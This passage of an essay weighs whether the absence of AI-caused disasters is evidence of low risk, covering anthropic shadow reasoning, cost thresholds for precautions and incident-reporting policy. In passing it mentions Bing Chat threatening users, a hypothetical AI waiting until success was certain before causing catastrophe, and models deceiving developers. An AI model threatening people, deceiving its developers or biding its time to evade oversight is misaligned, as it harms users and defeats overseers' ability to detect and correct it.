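A defender of the anthropic shadow might reply that Jack's position differs from the astronomer's, because only the astronomer could have seen life end. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, a Martian who faces no danger and has read the whole history of the Earth. She knows everything relevant that Jack knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they could have had.

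Ordinary survivorship bias is different. If a researcher looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack doesn't show that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were bad for most who ate it. But if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. LeCun's list is like the first study because he picked technologies that had already turned out well, whereas in Thomas's view nobody picked the Earth from among many planets for having survived.

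Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and live. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. Anyone who wants to live should therefore treat surviving the first round as evidence that they picked the safer gun.

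The same reasoning applies to the Cold War. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and that both were equally plausible beforehand. Survival was 1 percent likely in the first case and 90 percent likely in the second, so the probability that the risk was high falls from 50 percent to about 1.1 percent. Some people say that we can't learn anything from our survival, since we would not be here otherwise, but Taylor gets the same answer from both of the main theories of how people should reason about their own existence.

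Counting survival as evidence can also strengthen the limits that Tegmark and Bostrom calculated. Using only the date of the Earth's formation, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that sterilising catastrophes happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas adds the fact that none has happened here since the Big Bang, which lowers the limit to once every 4.5 billion years.

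### Answers to Thomas

Many readers who had taken the shadow for granted changed their minds. Rose (2024), in a post that shares the paper's title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, put the chance of eventually agreeing with the whole paper above 80 percent. In the discussion that followed, Scott Alexander noted that the shadow might still hold if there are many inhabited planets and we accept something odd about reference classes, the groups of observers from which you treat yourself as a random sample.

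Suppose your reference class contains only beings who live at the same stage of their planet's history as you do. If there are enough planets, some such beings will exist no matter how dangerous planets are. You could take it for granted that you would be one of them, so being alive would not be evidence of a low risk. The first of Jack's three steps would no longer apply, and the bias would return.

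This rescue depends on an unusual reference class. Crisford points out that it is unclear what "the same stage" means for life on other planets, and that the conclusion changes if the class includes people who lived earlier. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, tried a more usual reference class with two planets. In his example, survival was still evidence against high risk under both theories, lowering its probability from 50 percent to 38.5 percent under one and 35.7 percent under the other. Philip Trammell, who defended Thomas's argument in the same discussion, thought even this small gap between the theories had a different cause, and knew of nobody who had argued for the reference class that the shadow depends on.

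Thomas admits that the argument depends on a disputed assumption. If Jack knows the chance of an eruption, he should be exactly that confident that one will happen, without adjusting for how many people would exist in each case. Some philosophers would make that adjustment, but they would then have to make it for ordinary coin tosses too, whenever the result affects how many people are born. Those who believe in the shadow must say which theory of reasoning they are using and accept its other consequences.

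### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow cannot explain why there has been no agreed major AI-caused disaster. In Ćirković's formula, Q is the chance that *somebody* survives to look back, not the share of people who survive. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the survivors wrote about it at length. The table shows how quickly the supposed bias shrinks as Q rises, for a catastrophe with a 50 percent chance of happening.

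| Chance that observers survive the catastrophe | Share of survivors' histories that include it | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 times |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 times |
| 100% | 50% | None |

An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $10 billion, or an engineered virus that killed a million people, would belong in the last row. Billions of people would survive to record either one. If we should have seen such disasters by now were dangerous AI near, we can't explain their absence by saying that no one would have survived to notice them.

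The anthropic shadow matters, if at all, only to someone who expects AI to cause extinction without causing smaller disasters first. If Thomas is right, survival is ordinary evidence even for that person. Four years of survival would then be weak evidence against a low yearly risk of extinction only because four years is a short time, as it is for smaller disasters, and not because no one would be left to observe an extinction.

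Most extinction scenarios also have milder versions that would leave traces. Taylor relates a point from Michael Vassar about nuclear war, which would probably not kill everyone. If such wars were as likely as some defenders of the anthropic shadow suppose, most people would live after one, as descendants of the survivors who rebuilt. We do not, and the anthropic shadow cannot explain why. Similarly, if AI were already likely to cause human extinction, we would expect some attempts to fail partway, killing many people but not everyone. The absence of such partial catastrophes is therefore evidence against that level of risk, and no selection effect removes it. It is weaker evidence against the risk from an AI system that would wait until it was sure to succeed.

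## Whether missing evidence is a reason to wait

The absence of even partial catastrophes makes it less likely that dangerous AI is near, but a government still has to decide whether the remaining probability justifies precautions. Someone who says "there is no evidence that AI will cause a disaster" may mean that a disaster is improbable, that governments should do nothing, or both. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a homeowner can sensibly insure against a fire she thinks unlikely. She can also sensibly refuse a policy that costs more than the house, even if she fears a fire.

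### The decision threshold

A precaution is worth taking if:

probability of disaster × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost

The lowest probability that justifies it is therefore:

threshold = cost / (loss × share prevented)

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a $2 billion precaution would prevent 10 percent of that loss, or $100 billion. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 2 percent ($2 billion divided by $100 billion). An official who puts the chance at 5 percent should take the precaution. If the absence of major AI disasters so far lowers that estimate to 4 percent, the official should still take it, but not if the estimate falls to 0.5 percent.

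The clean record would lower a 5 percent probability below the threshold only if its likelihood ratio were under 0.39. With the same 2 percent chance of a false alarm as before, a disaster would need to have been at least 62 percent likely by now if the danger were real. The table shows the same calculation for cheaper and more expensive precautions, each preventing 10 percent of the loss.

| Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 5%? | At 4%? | At 0.5%? |
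|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion | 2% | Yes | Yes | No |
| $20 billion | 20% | No | No | No |

The absence of major AI-caused disasters so far changes a decision about a precaution only if it moves the estimated probability of danger across the threshold at which that precaution is justified. Less burdensome precautions are justified at lower probabilities, so a sceptic and a worried person may disagree about the danger and still both support the least burdensome precaution and oppose the most burdensome one.

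When many lives are at stake, even a small probability of disaster can justify acting. American agencies generally value preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

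These results depend on how much of the risk the money would remove. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, the money would remove almost none of the risk, and even a high probability of disaster would not justify the spending.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe why it is hard for officials to wait for more evidence before regulating AI. The best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years to pass and evidence about harm is slow to appear. Developers also know things about their models that they don't publish. The paper calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do no good, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

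Whether to wait depends on what the government would learn by waiting. Suppose the official with the 5 percent estimate could find out for certain within a year whether the danger was real. Taking the $2 billion precaution now prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, for an expected net gain of $3 billion. Waiting would probably save the $2 billion, because there is a 95 percent chance that the danger is not real. If a year's delay gives up a fifth of the protection, waiting is better, with an expected net gain of $3.9 billion. If the delay gives up half the protection, the expected net gain from waiting is only $2.4 billion, so acting now is better.

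But if the year brings no useful evidence, the official gives up protection for nothing. Another year without a disaster may not be useful evidence, because it is likely whether or not a dangerous system is about to arrive. Waiting for more evidence therefore makes sense only if somebody is collecting evidence that could change the decision.

### The case against waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before acting. Developers choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because the documents could help the other side in court. Some harms are much easier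 to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco opposed any action not "supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued against climate action by calling the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues ask readers to match these two quotations to their sources, along with a third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill.

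The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous, because people who demanded evidence for a false alarm would have sounded the same. Tobacco is also an imperfect example of missing evidence, because by 1965 the evidence was strong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes studies from the 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer, including one that found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm while they told the public the question was open. Oil companies did much the same. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

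Both cases show that companies can have evidence that the public lacks. This could happen with AI too, since developers test models long before anyone else can use them. But Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that many AI developers have published safety frameworks.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, says that evidence-based policy should draw on theory, simulation and history as well as observed harms. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would do enormous damage. That is correct, but physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do. A prediction about AI can justify action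 before any harm occurs if the theory behind it is good enough.

Its history of the internet supports acting early for another reason. In 1976, when networks still served a small, trusted community, researchers already warned that most operating systems were very hard to secure. Twelve years later, a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By then, many insecure designs had become standard and were hard to replace. In terms of the threshold, waiting can raise a precaution's cost or reduce the share of the loss it prevents.

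### The case against acting on guesses

The calculation needs a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has a usable one for human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters also have no reliable theory of how it would happen, as they do for asteroid impacts, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they can only guess.

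Guesses about the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is at least 2 percent, the experts' median would justify it but the superforecasters' would not.

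A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster hugely overstates rare risks, yet under a common scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of the other one scoring higher. The same method gives an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates.

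Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's guess is not such a reason. They compare relying on tiny or poorly grounded probabilities of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the stakes are infinite. If the possible loss is large enough, this reasoning would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability.

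Precautions against harms that never come still have downsides. A ban on open-weight models would take useful tools from researchers and small companies, and nobody can reliably measure the benefits people would lose. The ban might also make disasters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if a few companies control powerful AI, many products will depend on the same few models and share their flaws. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through computers that shared the flaws of Microsoft Windows.

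This possibility can change the calculation a great deal. Suppose the $2 billion precaution has a 40 percent chance of preventing 10 percent of the trillion-dollar loss and a 60 percent chance of increasing the loss by 5 percent. On average, it would prevent only 1 percent of the loss, so its threshold would rise from 2 to 20 percent.

These are good arguments against banning things because of a particular forecast of extinction. They are weaker against precautions for smaller disasters, such as large cyberattacks, because there are past attacks to learn from. Doing nothing also depends on a guess about the risk. If a precaution is worth its cost only when the probability of disaster is above 2 percent, an official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since they confidently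 say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

### Uncertainty is not safety

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) describes a cruder mistake, which is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of this for arguing that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, that extinction by AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that we should go ahead with AI.

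Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. We wouldn't know what to expect, and we wouldn't find that reassuring. Thinking of 99 harmless reasons for the visit would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1 percent, because the reasons may not be equally likely. Historical precedents conflict. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, but by Alexander's account more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. To choose between these comparisons, we need a reason to think that AI is more like an invention or more like a new species.

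He also recalls doctors saying early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Inferring disaster from deep uncertainty is just as bad as inferring safety from it, and Alexander does not do so. He put the chance of extinction at 33 percent and thought AI might well turn out fine. Cowen's argument is more reasonable as a warning against trusting long chains of speculation, but that warning is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety.

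### Belief and plausibility

If a single probability hides how little people know, they could report their ignorance separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes doing this with a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your "belief" in rolling a star is 17 percent, because you have evidence of a star on one of the six sides. The "plausibility" of a star is 67 percent, because only the two blank sides are ruled out. If you assume the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 33 percent.

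An expert can likewise divide 100 percent among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the share given to evidence for the catastrophe, and plausibility is that share plus ignorance. Lohn calculates probability without ignorance, by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. As the table shows, two experts who both say "25 percent" may mean very different things.

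| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows little | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The clean record affects belief and plausibility differently. Suppose someone starts with 1 percent for a catastrophe, 4 percent against and 95 percent ignorance, and the clean record supports "no catastrophe" with a strength of 10 percent and is otherwise uninformative. Combining the two with Dempster's rule, a standard method that Lohn describes, leaves belief at about 1 percent and lowers plausibility from 96 to 86 percent. Belief hardly changes because there was little evidence for a catastrophe to begin with, and plausibility stays high because the clean record is only weak evidence against one.

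Lohn's method does not show what to do. If the threshold for taking the precaution is 2 percent, this person's belief is below it and the plausibility is far above it, so the decision depends on how much weight to give to ignorance. Lohn thinks that high plausibility might motivate stronger action, but almost any poorly understood danger is highly plausible in this sense. The methods of combining opinions can also disagree. If one expert assigns 15 percent to a catastrophe, another assigns 20 percent, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a plausibility of 4 percent and a rival method gives 32 percent. This problem does not affect Lohn's practical advice, which is that officials who ask experts for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

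### Precautions that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them document risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

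Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures, including mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI turns out. They also say that remarkably little is known about how malicious people use AI. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend incident reporting and outside evaluation. Developers may object that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, but Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people that stricter rules were needed.

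Better reporting would make a year without reported near misses stronger evidence against near-term dangerous AI. Suppose a serious near miss is 60 percent likely in a given year if dangerous AI is near and 20 percent likely if it is not. If the public hears about only a quarter of such events, a year without reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which would lower a 30 percent estimate that dangerous AI is near to only 28 percent. If the public hears about 95 percent of them, the ratio is 0.53, and the same estimate would fall to 19 percent. Sceptics who expect the good record to continue therefore have as much reason as anyone to want thorough reporting.

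Current laws do not provide the missing evidence. Gomez, Harré and colleagues found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after somebody has been harmed. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer, even if nobody has been harmed, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many break-ins like those of 2026 would probably not have to be reported, though those break-ins were among the year's most useful evidence.

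Other fields act on warning signs instead of waiting for harm. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for AI, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon or thieves copying a model's parameters. Good criteria are hard to write, however. When the researchers tested theirs on ten incidents, the criteria excluded an alleged ricin plot that the researchers had classed as a near miss.

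Outside testing can produce evidence sooner, since testers don't have to wait for an accident or an attack. But Bengio and colleagues warn that testers who find no danger have not shown that the danger is low, especially if they had little time or access. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use independent evaluators and to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer's own summary is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than a test by outsiders with access to the model.

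Governments could also decide in advance which test results would justify stricter rules. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety policy mainly on the abilities systems have demonstrated, while checking whether practical obstacles would stop an attacker from using them. A government that waited for widespread use would often be too late, because a single user can do harm with a dangerous ability. Governments could agree at the same time that a restriction would end on a set date unless new tests supported it, so sceptics would not have to prove that a disaster was impossible.
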